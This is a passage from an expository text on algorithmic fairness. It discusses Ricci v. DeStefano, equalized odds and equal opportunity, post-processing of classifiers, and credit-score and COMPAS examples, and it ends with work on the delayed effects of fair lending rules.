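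The firefighter data come from the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, the city of New Haven held promotion exams for lieutenants and captains. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. Both minority pass rates were far below 80 percent of the white rate, and all ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit and threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed then sued, and the Court ruled that the city had committed disparate treatment.

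The Court ruled for them five to four. It held that an employer may take such a race-based step only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Exam results that fail the 80 percent rule are not enough, because the employer could still defend the exam as job-related. New Haven's consultants had interviewed officers, observed them on duty and drawn the questions from approved training materials. The Court saw no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that the city had refused an equally good alternative with less disparate impact.

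Part of the Court's reasoning in Ricci applies directly to repair. The Court argued that if an employer may not rescore a test by race, it certainly may not discard the whole test for racial reasons. Repair is rescoring, which the Court treated as already unlawful. Feldman and colleagues wrote that Ricci presents "an interesting circularity" for any repair of disparate impact.

One reply is that the Court left employers free to consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, note that some learning methods resemble this kind of design, using group membership to train a classifier that doesn't need it afterwards. Repair does not fit this description, because if an employer repaired only the training data, new applicants' features would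 still reveal their groups and the guarantee of equal selection rates would be lost.

As an alternative, Feldman and colleagues suggest ranking people within categories other than the protected groups. Under a Texas law, the top ten percent of students at every high school qualify for the University of Texas. The university ranks students by school, not race, but because the two are correlated, the rule admits a more mixed class. This works only to the extent that schools are segregated. A policy of this type can itself face a claim of intentional discrimination, as in the dispute over Maryland middle schools now before the Supreme Court.

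Lipton and colleagues answer the objection differently, arguing that hiding the group from the classifier can be worse than using it openly. In a simulation, an employer had hired only on work experience, and men had more experience and shorter hair than women. A group-blind method equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected some short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men whom the old rule would have rejected.

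A similar thing happened with real applications to a master's programme in computer science, after the researchers relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The group-blind method turned down 43 applicants whom an ordinary classifier would have admitted. Five of them were women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. The method could raise the disparate impact ratio only from 0.71 to 0.78. Separate cutoffs for men and women raised it to almost 1, with accuracy less than one percent lower.

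Lipton and colleagues prove that, when estimates are accurate, separate cutoffs give the best accuracy for any required disparate impact ratio. Separate cutoffs also preserve the ranking within each group and can be set so that nobody in the disadvantaged group is made worse off. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues that blind methods also create bad incentives. For example, an admissions system that favours applicants from fields historically popular with women, such as human-computer interaction, disadvantages women who choose machine learning.

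This is a good argument against assuming that a group-blind method is fairer. It also supports repairing a single score, which is equivalent to using separate cutoffs for each group and does not reward people for traits such as hair length. But it does not make repair lawful for employment tests in the United States, because the 1991 provision bans both adjusted scores and separate cutoffs.

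## Equalized odds and equality of opportunity

The 80 percent rule compares the share of applicants a bank approves in each group, regardless of whether they would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues' criteria also use the recorded outcome Y, comparing the groups separately among people who repaid and people who defaulted. A bank can meet these criteria by adjusting the output of a classifier it has already trained.

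### The two definitions

Equalized odds requires, for both y = 0 and y = 1, that

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y)

For y = 1 the two sides are the groups' true positive rates, and for y = 0 they are the false positive rates. Equal opportunity keeps only the equation for y = 1:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Under equality of opportunity, applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, but applicants who would default may have different chances. The bank in the earlier example violates both this criterion and equalized odds, with true positive rates of 0.94 and 0.80 and false positive rates of 0.50 and 0.20.

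Under equalized odds, an observer who already knows whether someone repaid learns nothing more about that person's group from the bank's decision. Stated this way, the definition also applies to scores. If repayers' scores have the same distribution in both groups, and defaulters' scores do too, then applying any single cutoff to both groups satisfies equalized odds.

Hardt and colleagues object to statistical parity because it lets a bank approve qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, and because it rules out perfect prediction when base rates differ. The self-fulfilling prophecy described earlier satisfies parity but fails equal opportunity, with true positive rates of 0.59 and 0.20 in the two groups.

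A perfect predictor would approve the 68 repayers in group A = 1, the 50 in group A = 0 and nobody else. Its selection rates of 0.68 and 0.50 violate statistical parity and even the 80 percent rule. But its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates are. Allowing a perfect predictor is an advantage of equalized odds only if the recorded outcomes are trustworthy.

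### Adjusting a yes/no classifier

Changing a classifier's outputs without retraining it is called post-processing. The adjusted rule, which Hardt and colleagues call a derived predictor, uses only the original decision and the applicant's group, and it may toss a coin. For each group the bank picks two numbers: p₁, the chance of a loan for people the classifier approved, and p₀, the chance for people it rejected. The group's new rates are

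new false positive rate = p₁ × FPR + p₀ × (1 − FPR)

new true positive rate = p₁ × TPR + p₀ × (1 − TPR)

where FPR and TPR are the original rates. Picture a square with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Rejecting everyone puts a group at the corner (0, 0), and approving everyone puts it at (1, 1). Keeping the original decisions puts it at (FPR, TPR), and reversing them all puts it at (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR). By mixing these four policies, the bank can reach any point in the four-sided figure between them, and no point outside it.

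Equalized odds requires both groups to end up at the same point, so that point has to lie in both groups' figures. For equal opportunity, they only need to end up at the same height. In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) write the search for the most accurate adjustment as a linear program with four unknowns, the two chances for each group.

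Suppose the classifier's false and true positive rates are (0.2, 0.9) in group A = 1 and (0.3, 0.7) in group A = 0. The region of achievable rates for group A = 0 lies inside the region for group A = 1, so the bank can bring group A = 1 down to (0.3, 0.7) but cannot bring group A = 0 up to (0.2, 0.9). To meet equalized odds, it keeps a random 76 percent of its approvals in group A = 1 and approves a random 19 percent of those it had rejected in that group.

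Equal opportunity gives the bank more choice. It can cancel 22 percent of its approvals in group A = 1, which lowers the true positive rate there to 0.7 and the false positive rate to about 0.16. Or it can approve two thirds of the people it had rejected in group A = 0, which raises the true positive rate there to 0.9 but also raises the false positive rate to about 0.77. The table counts the expected mistakes if each group has 100 people, half of whom repay.

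| Adjustment | Rates in group A = 1 (false positive, true positive) | Rates in group A = 0 (false positive, true positive) | Wrong decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.70 | 45 |
| Equalized odds | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.70 | 60 |
| Equal opportunity, lowering A = 1 | 0.16, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.70 | 53 |
| Equal opportunity, raising A = 0 | 0.20, 0.90 | 0.77, 0.90 | 58 |

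If turning away a repayer costs as much as lending to a defaulter, the cheapest way to meet either criterion is to treat repayers in group A = 1 worse. Treating repayers in group A = 0 better is the cheaper way to meet equal opportunity only if turning away a repayer costs at least 1.3 times as much.

The two figures don't always nest. In the earlier bank example, the points are (0.50, 0.94) for group A = 1 and (0.20, 0.80) for group A = 0, and neither figure contains the other. The best common point is about (0.46, 0.86). To reach it, the bank cancels 8 percent of its approvals in group A = 1 and approves 32 percent of the people it had rejected in group A = 0. Repayers in group A = 0 are approved slightly more often, and the number of wrong decisions rises from 40 to about 54.

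The bank also needs to know each person's group. Awasthi and colleagues studied the case where the records used to compute the coin-toss chances contain errors about group membership, but the bank knows each new applicant's true group. They found that the adjustment never widens either gap if the errors are unrelated to the classifier's decisions among people with the same group and outcome, and if the two groups' error rates add up to no more than 1. Even slight violations of these conditions can make the adjusted classifier less fair than the original.

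### Equality by making one group worse off

In the first example, equalized odds leaves every decision for group A = 0 unchanged. In group A = 1, the bank turns away more people who would have repaid and approves more who will default. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and consider it rarely justified. They imagine a cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than white ones. Its developers first adjust it to catch as many more cases among Black patients as they can without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. If a gap remains, they can close it only by relabelling some white patients as low risk, and so missing cancers the system would have found.

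Fairlearn, a common fairness toolkit, does something similar. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran its introductory example on the Adult data with somewhat larger decision trees. Whether they equalized selection rates, true positive rates or true negative rates, the toolkit closed the gap partly by lowering the better-off group's rate. Researchers usually report only the gap between groups, which doesn't show whether a group's rate fell. For example, all three adjusted rules in the table above have a true positive gap of zero, but repayers fare much better under one of them.

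*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives an example in which equal error rates harm some members of both groups. Suppose doctors should screen anyone whose risk of diabetes is above 1.5 percent. Under that rule, they miss 1.7 percent of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1 percent of Asian patients with it. To miss 0.7 percent in each group, they could screen white patients above a risk of 0.9 percent and Asian patients above 2.5 percent. Asian patients with a 2 percent risk then go without a test that would benefit them, and white patients with a 1 percent risk get a test they don't need.

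Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. A minimum true positive rate of 0.9 would rule out the cheap solutions in the table. The bank would then have to approve many more defaulters in group A = 0 or find better data about that group. Hardt and colleagues partly anticipate the problem by recommending post-processing only when a company can no longer improve its features or collect more data, but neither criterion requires a company to try those steps first.

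### Adjusting a score

A bank that has kept its classifier's score R, and not only the yes/no decisions, can consider different cutoffs. Each cutoff gives a group a false positive rate and a true positive rate, which can be plotted as a point. As the bank lowers the cutoff from the highest score to the lowest, the point moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and traces the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the curve rises steeply towards the top left corner, the score separates that group's repayers from its defaulters well.

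For equal opportunity, the bank chooses one true positive rate and gives each group the cutoff that achieves it on that group's ROC curve. If the curves have no gaps, the bank doesn't need to randomize any decisions. It can quickly find the most profitable rate because its cost is a convex function of that rate.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because both groups must be at the same point, and their curves may meet only at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The bank then has to randomize. It gives a group two cutoffs, approves everyone above the higher one, rejects everyone below the lower one and approves those in between at random. This lets it reach points below a group's curve but never above it. A point that both groups can reach can't be above either curve, so the best points lie on whichever curve is lower at each false positive rate. If the score predicts repayment less well in group A = 0 throughout,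 the bank has to treat group A = 1 as if its score were equally poor.

Randomizing in this way may be hard to defend to an applicant who was rejected by chance. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove that without randomness a classifier can satisfy equalized odds only under rather restrictive conditions on the data. But they also worry about using randomness in high-stakes decisions, and attribute the problem to equalized odds being a criterion for groups that ignores what happens to individuals. Dwork and colleagues' fair classifier also uses randomness, but to give similar people similar chances. Under equalized odds, two applicants with the same score and the same group can receive different decisions just to make error rates match across groups.

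Randomized decisions can become unnecessary if the true and false positive rates are allowed to differ slightly between groups. In an example from Cruz and Hardt (2023), *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, allowing a difference of up to 0.05 in each rate is enough for the best solution to use ordinary cutoffs.

Nobody can verify exact equality from a sample, so it is not a realistic target. If a test file contains two repayers from one group and three from the other, the first group's true positive rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second's only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The rates then match only if the classifier approves all five repayers or none. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) therefore tests for a gap of at least some size α. By its formula, about 103,000 records are enough to distinguish a gap of 0.1 from no gap with 95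 percent confidence, if the rarest combination of group and outcome makes up a tenth of the population.

### When post-processing is the best one can do

One might expect a classifier trained to be fair from the start to beat one that somebody corrects afterwards. Hardt and colleagues prove that it cannot if the score is Bayes optimal, meaning that it equals the exact probability of repayment given everything the bank knows about the applicant:

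R*(x, a) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a)

In that case, no matter how the bank weighs its mistakes, at least one of the best rules satisfying equalized odds uses only the score and the group. The same is true of equal opportunity.

Any fair classifier that uses all the features can be replaced by a rule that uses only the applicant's score and group. The new rule swaps the applicant's features for those of a random person with the same score and group, then applies the original classifier. Since the score is the exact chance of repayment, the other features add no information about Y. The new rule has the same true and false positive rates in each group as the original classifier, and the same expected loss.

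No real score is Bayes optimal, so Hardt and colleagues also bound the damage from an imperfect one. Take the share of people above a given cutoff under the real score and under the ideal one, separately for each group and outcome, and let d be the largest difference at any cutoff. If no mistake costs more than 1, then

expected loss after post-processing ≤ best possible fair loss + 2√2 × d

If d is 0.01, post-processing gives a loss per applicant at most 0.028 higher than that of the best fair rule. This bound does not show whether the best fair rule is itself good.

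Woodworth and colleagues show how badly post-processing can fail when the bank starts from a yes/no classifier instead of a score. In one version of their example, half of all applicants repay. Group membership matches the outcome 90 percent of the time, a single feature X matches it 80 percent of the time, and X is independent of group membership given the outcome. The most accurate classifier ignores X, approves everyone in group A = 1 and rejects everyone in group A = 0, and it is wrong 10 percent of the time. Its decisions contain no information except the group, so the only rules derived from it that satisfy equalized odds give everyone the same chance of approval, and they are wrong half the time. A bank that used X alone would also satisfy equalized odds but be wrong only 20 percent of the time.

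This doesn't contradict the optimality result, because the bank lost the information about X when it reduced the score to yes or no. The exact probabilities of repayment in this example are 0.97 and 0.69 in group A = 1, depending on X, and 0.31 and 0.03 in group A = 0. If the bank had kept them, it could have used a cutoff of 0.8 for A = 1 and 0.2 for A = 0, which amounts to deciding by X.

Keeping the score does not help if the model is too simple. Woodworth and colleagues also consider linear models limited to a few features. A model limited to one feature uses the group, because it is slightly more predictive than X, and no later adjustment can recover what X would have added. They conclude that fairness has to be part of training, with a correction on fresh data afterwards. But they also prove that finding the best fair yes/no classifier is computationally intractable in general. Tang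 and Zhang similarly prove that, for yes/no classifiers, training with the constraint does at least as well as correcting the decisions later.

To test how much this matters on real data, Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six data sets, mostly from the US census. They compared 20 methods, including several designed to produce fair models. Earlier comparisons were often uneven because they held post-processing to exact equality while allowing other methods a gap, or started the methods from models of different quality. Cruz and Hardt compared all the methods with the same size gap. To find out how good each model's underlying score was, they also reversed its fairness step by choosing the group cutoffs that made the model most accurate.

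On every data set and at every size of gap, post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error. This suggests that failures like the one Woodworth and colleagues constructed are rare in ordinary tabular data, where current methods probably produce scores close to the ideal. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate underlying score came from a model trained with a fairness method. Their results therefore support starting from the best available score, but they do not justify ignoring fairness methods during training.

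*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) builds on the same idea. It first chooses the best true and false positive rates for each group, then randomizes a classifier's decisions to achieve them.

### The credit score study

Hardt and colleagues tried out their criteria on 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which run from 300 to 850. They compared four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people. A person counted as in default if they were at least 90 days late on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. The imagined lender breaks even on people with an 82 percent chance of not defaulting, and chooses its cutoffs to maximize profit under one of five rules:

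- Under maximum profit, each group has the cutoff at which 82 percent of its members don't default.
- The race-blind rule uses a single cutoff, at which 82 percent of people overall don't default.
- Equal opportunity gives each group a cutoff so that the same share of non-defaulters qualifies.
- Equalized odds uses two cutoffs per group, with coin tosses in between, so that the same shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters qualify.
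- Statistical parity gives each group a cutoff so that the same share of all its members qualifies.

| Rule | Profit as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 100% |
| Race-blind | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity costs the lender 7.2 percent of its profit, less than a quarter of what statistical parity costs. Black non-defaulters are at a disadvantage under both the race-blind cutoff and the maximum-profit rule, but have an advantage under statistical parity.

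Equalized odds costs the lender nearly three times as much as equal opportunity because the scores predict default best for white people. Equal opportunity lets the lender use that extra accuracy to turn away white defaulters, but equalized odds requires white defaulters to be as likely to get a loan as defaulters in the group with the least accurate scores. The lender therefore lends more cautiously, which makes it slightly harder for non-defaulters in every group to get a loan.

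Equal opportunity, by contrast, makes it easier for minority defaulters to get a loan, which is a doubtful benefit. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that borrowers who default incur fees and penalties and damage their future credit.

The profit figures illustrate the criteria and are not a forecast for a real lender. Default on any account is much more common than default on a particular new loan. At a score of 620, the rates are 18 percent and about 2 percent. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account because it shows the differences between the rules more clearly. For anyone rerunning the study, the group totals loaded by Responsibly, a fairness toolkit, add up to only 174,047 people.

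Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia have since applied the same idea to groups defined by the income of the area where people live. In *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) found that separate cutoffs for people in lower-income areas could significantly narrow the gap in true positive rates.

### Does the criterion reward better data?

Hardt and colleagues argue that their criteria also improve a company's incentives. A lender that only maximizes profit may decide that a small group is not worth learning to classify accurately. Creditworthy people in that group are then refused loans because the lender can't identify them, and they can do nothing about it. Under equality of opportunity or equalized odds, the lender itself loses more from classifying poorly, and it can reduce that loss by collecting better data.

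The table shows how many wrong decisions the lender in the example would avoid among 200 applicants if better data improved the rates for group A = 0 from (0.3, 0.7) to the other group's (0.2, 0.9). It assumes that half of each group repays, that both kinds of mistake cost the same, and that the lender always meets the criterion at the lowest cost.

| Criterion | 100 applicants in each group | 10 in group A = 0, 190 in group A = 1 |
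|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 1.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 23 | 2.8 |
| Equalized odds | 30 | 30 |

With no criterion, the lender gains almost nothing from better data on a group of 10. Equal opportunity nearly doubles that gain, but it remains small because the lender can comply at little cost by approving most of the 10. Under equalized odds the gain is twenty times as large as with no criterion, because the lender has to make worse decisions about the other 190 applicants until it can judge the 10 more accurately.

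Formal models support the argument. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) study a firm whose data underrate a disadvantaged group. Without a fairness constraint, the errors affect only the firm's decisions about that group, so a firm with few such applicants loses little by not correcting the errors. A fairness constraint links the two groups' cutoffs, so errors about one group distort decisions about both.

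*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) finds a similar effect with a different fairness rule. Suppose a job portal has one majority candidate known to be worth 1 and n minority candidates, one of whom is worth slightly more, 1 + ε, but which one is unknown. A portal that only maximizes value recommends the majority candidate, and would gain just ε from identifying the better minority candidate. A fair portal must sometimes recommend a minority candidate at random, who is worth only (1 + ε)/n on average, so it would gain much more from identifying the best one.

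Corbett-Davies and Goel object that a gap in error rates is poor evidence that the data are worse for one group. They estimated the risk of rearrest for a violent offence in the COMPAS records and supposed that a court would detain everyone whose risk exceeded 25 percent. A much larger share of Black than white defendants would be detained without going on to reoffend. But the predictions were about equally good for both groups, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. The gap arose because 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants were rearrested for violence. If release is the favourable decision, this is a gap in true positive rates, so the objection applies directly to equal opportunity.

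They then deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants less accurate by grouping low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. Since the average risk was below 25 percent, this moved people under the cutoff. The gap vanished when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing. The court would then satisfy equality of opportunity, but it would be detaining Black defendants by chance rather than because they were the most dangerous.

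This shows that a company can pass the test with worse data, but not that it would want to. By the optimality result, group cutoffs on the most informative score give a decision-maker a loss no higher than any rule based on a degraded score. A company that is legally barred from using separate cutoffs has more reason to degrade its data, because it could drop a feature that is informative mainly about one group without referring to anyone's group. Equalized odds makes this harder, since the share of reoffenders whom the court releases would also have to match.

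The way one measures the gap also affects the incentive to collect data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) criticizes a metric that weights each group's gap by the group's share of the data. Under this metric, collecting more records about a minority increases its weight and can turn a pass into a fail, even though the model treats nobody worse. Equalized odds avoids this problem because it compares rates calculated separately for each group, regardless of size. Woodworth and colleagues chose their measure of approximate fairness for the same reason.

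The people a company classifies may also change their behaviour. Consider a tax office that rewards people it classifies as honest. Being honest raises a person's chance of the reward by the difference between the true and false positive rates. In the example above, that difference is 0.7 in group A = 1 and 0.4 in group A = 0. Equalized odds makes it 0.4 for everyone. If the office instead meets equal opportunity by raising group A = 0 to a false positive rate of 0.77 and a true positive rate of 0.9, the difference in that group is only 0.13, so its members have little reason to be honest.

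Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, first equalize error rates by randomized post-processing and then adjust the stakes, such as the size of a fine or a benefit, until both groups behave alike. Equal error rates alone may not make the groups behave alike, because honest behaviour can be more burdensome for one group than the other. The drawback of their solution is that two people who receive the same decision may face different fines because they belong to different groups.

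## What criteria based on recorded outcomes cannot detect

To check equalized odds or equality of opportunity, an auditor needs three facts about each person: their group A, their recorded outcome Y, and the score R or decision Ŷ they received. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of these three, meaning how often each combination occurs. Often only an oblivious test is possible, because the company keeps its formula and training data secret. But such a test doesn't use information about what the features mean or where the recorded outcomes came from.

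### Two scenarios with identical data

Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios to show what a test based on recorded outcomes can miss. In a lending version of both scenarios, 88 percent of group A = 1 and 12 percent of group A = 0 repay their loans.

In the first scenario, the lender knows which language each applicant speaks at home, which reveals the applicant's group but has no other connection to repayment. The lender also has a measure of financial activity, which averages 1 among repayers and −1 among defaulters in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate score adds 1 to this measure for group A = 1 and subtracts 1 for group A = 0. This profiles applicants by group, since two applicants from different groups who both have a financial activity of 1 score 2 and 0, giving them estimated repayment chances of 98 and 50 percent.

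In the second scenario, repayment depends only on income. An applicant with income r, measured on a suitable scale, repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2r)). Group A = 1 is richer on average. The most accurate score is income, and the lender never looks at anyone's group.

The two lenders' records are identical if the scores have the same distribution in each group and the same chance of repayment at each score.

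- **Distribution of scores.** In the profiling scenario, group A = 1 consists of 88 percent repayers, whose scores centre on 2, and 12 percent defaulters, whose scores centre on 0. In group A = 0, the 12 percent who repay centre on 0 and the 88 percent who default centre on −2. Hardt and colleagues gave incomes in the second scenario exactly these distributions.
- **Chance of repayment.** In the profiling scenario, the odds of repayment start at e² to 1 in group A = 1 and 1 to e² in group A = 0. Financial activity of x multiplies them by e^(2x). The odds at a score of r are therefore e^(2r) to 1 in both groups, which is the formula for income.

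Every combination of group, outcome and score is then equally common in the two scenarios. With a cutoff of 0, for example, both lenders approve 98 percent of repayers in group A = 1 and 50 percent in group A = 0. Both fail equalized odds, and both can satisfy it by subtracting 1 from every score in group A = 1 and adding 1 to every score in group A = 0. This adjustment ends the profiling in the first scenario. In the second, the lender then treats people with the same income and chance of repayment differently because of their group, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

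Access to the features would not show the auditor which explanation is correct either. A single dataset could contain all three, with income equal to financial activity plus or minus 1, and fit both explanations. The auditor has to know what the columns mean and how they affect each other. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, but do not accept a pass as proof of fairness.

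### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Recorded outcomes may reflect prejudice, for example when a lender uses loan officers' past decisions, rather than repayment, as Y. *A Clarification of the Nuances in the Fairness Metrics Landscape* (Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, 2022) calls this labelling bias.

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each group, and 50 in each group would be good at the job. The recorded outcomes are managers' ratings. Half of the good workers in group A = 0 have taken a career break, and the managers underrate them for it. The classifier takes career breaks as an input and learns to reproduce the ratings.

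| | Group A = 1 | Group A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers | 50 | 50 |
| Good workers with a good rating | 50 | 25 |
| Applicants the classifier hires | 50 | 25 |
| Measured true positive rate | 50/50 = 1.00 | 25/25 = 1.00 |
| Actual true positive rate | 50/50 = 1.00 | 25/50 = 0.50 |

The measured false positive rate is 0 in both groups, so the classifier satisfies equalized odds even though it rejects half of the good workers in group A = 0. Statistical parity ignores the ratings, so it would reveal a problem. Castelnovo and colleagues recommend considering statistical parity when the recorded outcome is not objective.

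Random errors have a different effect. Suppose the managers underrate a random half of the good workers in group A = 0, and a second classifier hires 40 of the 50 good workers and 10 of the 50 others in each group. The measured true positive rate in group A = 0 is 20/25, or 0.80, which is correct. But the measured false positive rate is 30/75, or 0.40, because 20 of the 30 hires rated as bad are actually good workers. In group A = 1 it is 0.20. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the way to equalize these rates with the fewest mistakes is to hire 60 people from group A = 1 instead of 50, including 20 bad workers instead of 10. The employer would then treat the groups unequally, even though their true false positive rates were already equal.

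Ceccon and colleagues could measure the harm from their deliberately biased labels because they had kept the original labels for testing. An employer that has only biased ratings cannot measure this harm.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even an objective outcome such as repayment is usually missing for some people. A bank has to grant a loan to learn whether the applicant repays it, and Castelnovo and colleagues point out that approved applicants are almost certainly unrepresentative of all applicants. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

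Suppose 50 people in each group would repay a loan, and the bank's old rule approved 40 of them in group A = 1 but only 20 in group A = 0. A new classifier approves 90 percent of the repayers whom the old rule approved and 10 percent of those it rejected. The bank has repayment records only for the people the old rule approved, so it measures a true positive rate of 0.90 in both groups. The actual rates are 0.74 (37/50) in group A = 1 and 0.42 (21/50) in group A = 0, but the bank cannot detect this gap without repayment data on the people the old rule rejected.

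One remedy is to approve a few otherwise rejected applicants at random and observe their outcomes. This costs a bank money, and in some settings it is hard to defend. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives the example of a court that decides bail by tossing a coin.

### Different error rates under one standard

A gap in error rates can also appear when the records are accurate and the decision-maker applies the same standard to everyone. The bank in the first example used one cutoff and accurate estimates, but its true positive rate was 0.80 for group A = 0 and 0.94 for the other group, because group A = 0 contained more low scorers and some low scorers repay.

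Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Whether a bank uses a double standard depends on how it treats applicants at the margin, those it only just approves or rejects. An error rate is an average that includes people far from the cutoff. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that gaps in error rates between groups reflect how risk is distributed in each group more than the quality of the decisions. The average risk in a group is its base rate, so groups with different base rates have different risk distributions whatever features one uses to estimate risk.

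In one hypothetical case, prosecutors begin to enforce minor drug laws, mostly against Black people. The new defendants are unlikely to commit violence, so the court releases them before trial. If the court used to detain 30 of every 100 Black defendants who would not have reoffended, and the policy adds 50 more such defendants, the share detained falls from 30 to 20 percent. The policy lowers the court's error rate for Black defendants even though it hurts them.

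Corbett-Davies and Goel also calculated what equal error rates would require in their COMPAS example, where the cutoff for detention is 25 percent. To detain the same share of white and Black defendants who would not reoffend, the court would need cutoffs of about 17 percent for white defendants and 31 percent for Black defendants. (Their text swaps the two figures, but their argument only works in this order.) The court would then detain some white defendants it considers safe enough to release, and release some Black defendants it considers too dangerous, whose victims would mostly come from their own communities. In the 2023 journal version, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors conclude that the usual fairness definitions typically lead to policies that some alternative would beat on every objective.

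Hardt and colleagues reply that someone has to bear the burden of the bank's uncertainty. The bank rejects ten repayers in group A = 0 only because it cannot tell them from forty defaulters. A single cutoff puts that burden on those ten people, while equalized odds shifts it to the bank.

This reply does not show that the bank used a double standard. The disagreement is about whether a bank owes equal treatment to people who look equally risky or to people who would in fact repay, so both sides can accept the same confusion matrix and still disagree about whether the bank is fair.

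A single cutoff holds everyone to the same standard only if the risk estimates are accurate for each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of COMPAS, where women with a score of 7 reoffend about as often as men with a score of 5, so a court that applies one cutoff to these scores is stricter with women. Using gender in the estimate would correct this. Biased labels are harder to correct, because an estimate trained on arrests will overstate the risk of any group that the police arrest more often for the same behaviour.

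More accurate predictions help on either view. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) defines a measure of how far a classifier departs from a single standard and proves that this departure shrinks, within a margin, as accuracy rises. The result also holds within each group.

### How a loan changes later credit scores

Recorded outcomes describe the population before a new rule takes effect. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what the rule then does to borrowers. In their simulation, a credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. A borrower who repays with probability p can therefore expect a change of

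75p − 150(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank wants only borrowers with p above 0.8. People between these two values would benefit from loans that the bank does not want to make.

Suppose that 20 percent of people in group A = 0 have a 0.9 chance of repaying, 30 percent have a 0.7 chance and 50 percent have a 0.5 chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

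| Share of the group that gets a loan | Chance of repayment among the last people added | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | +10.5 |
| 50% | 0.7 | +12.75 |
| 100% | 0.5 | −6.0 |

A bank that only maximizes profit lends to 20 percent of the group. A fairness criterion that raises this rate to 50 percent helps the group, but one that raises it beyond 84 percent lowers the group's average score. Liu and colleagues call the relationship between the lending rate and the change in average score the outcome curve. They prove that profit maximization never lowers the average score if a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be profitable for the bank than to raise the borrower's expected score. Statistical parity and equality of opportunity can each raise the average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The risk of lowering it is greatest when the disadvantaged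 group is small, because the bank loses less from bad loans to a few people than from turning away good customers in the larger group.

Liu and colleagues then compared Black and white borrowers using the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues studied. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a good loan, statistical parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equality of opportunity and profit maximization changed that average by about the same amount, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent so cautiously that none of the rules lowered the average.

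Liu and colleagues found settings in which equality of opportunity harms the disadvantaged group and demographic parity helps it, so equality of opportunity is not always the safer choice. Equality of opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if profit maximization already gives that group the higher true positive rate. Both criteria look better when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, because the bank would then lend that group too little without them.

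A bank could instead maximize the group's expected improvement directly, subject to a limit on lost profit. It would need a good model of how loans affect people. The paper's model covers a single round of lending, measures only average scores and assumes that a rejection does no harm.

Valdrighi and colleagues report that later studies of longer periods reached a similar conclusion, that enforcing a criterion in every round may not produce fairness overall and can hurt the disadvantaged group. They also ask when a fairer policy ends up better for the lender. A loan to an applicant exactly at the lender's break-even point costs the lender nothing on average. If the applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan is profitable, and if they default, the lender can refuse them next time. The lender therefore gains on average from accepting this applicant and others slightly below the break-even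 point.

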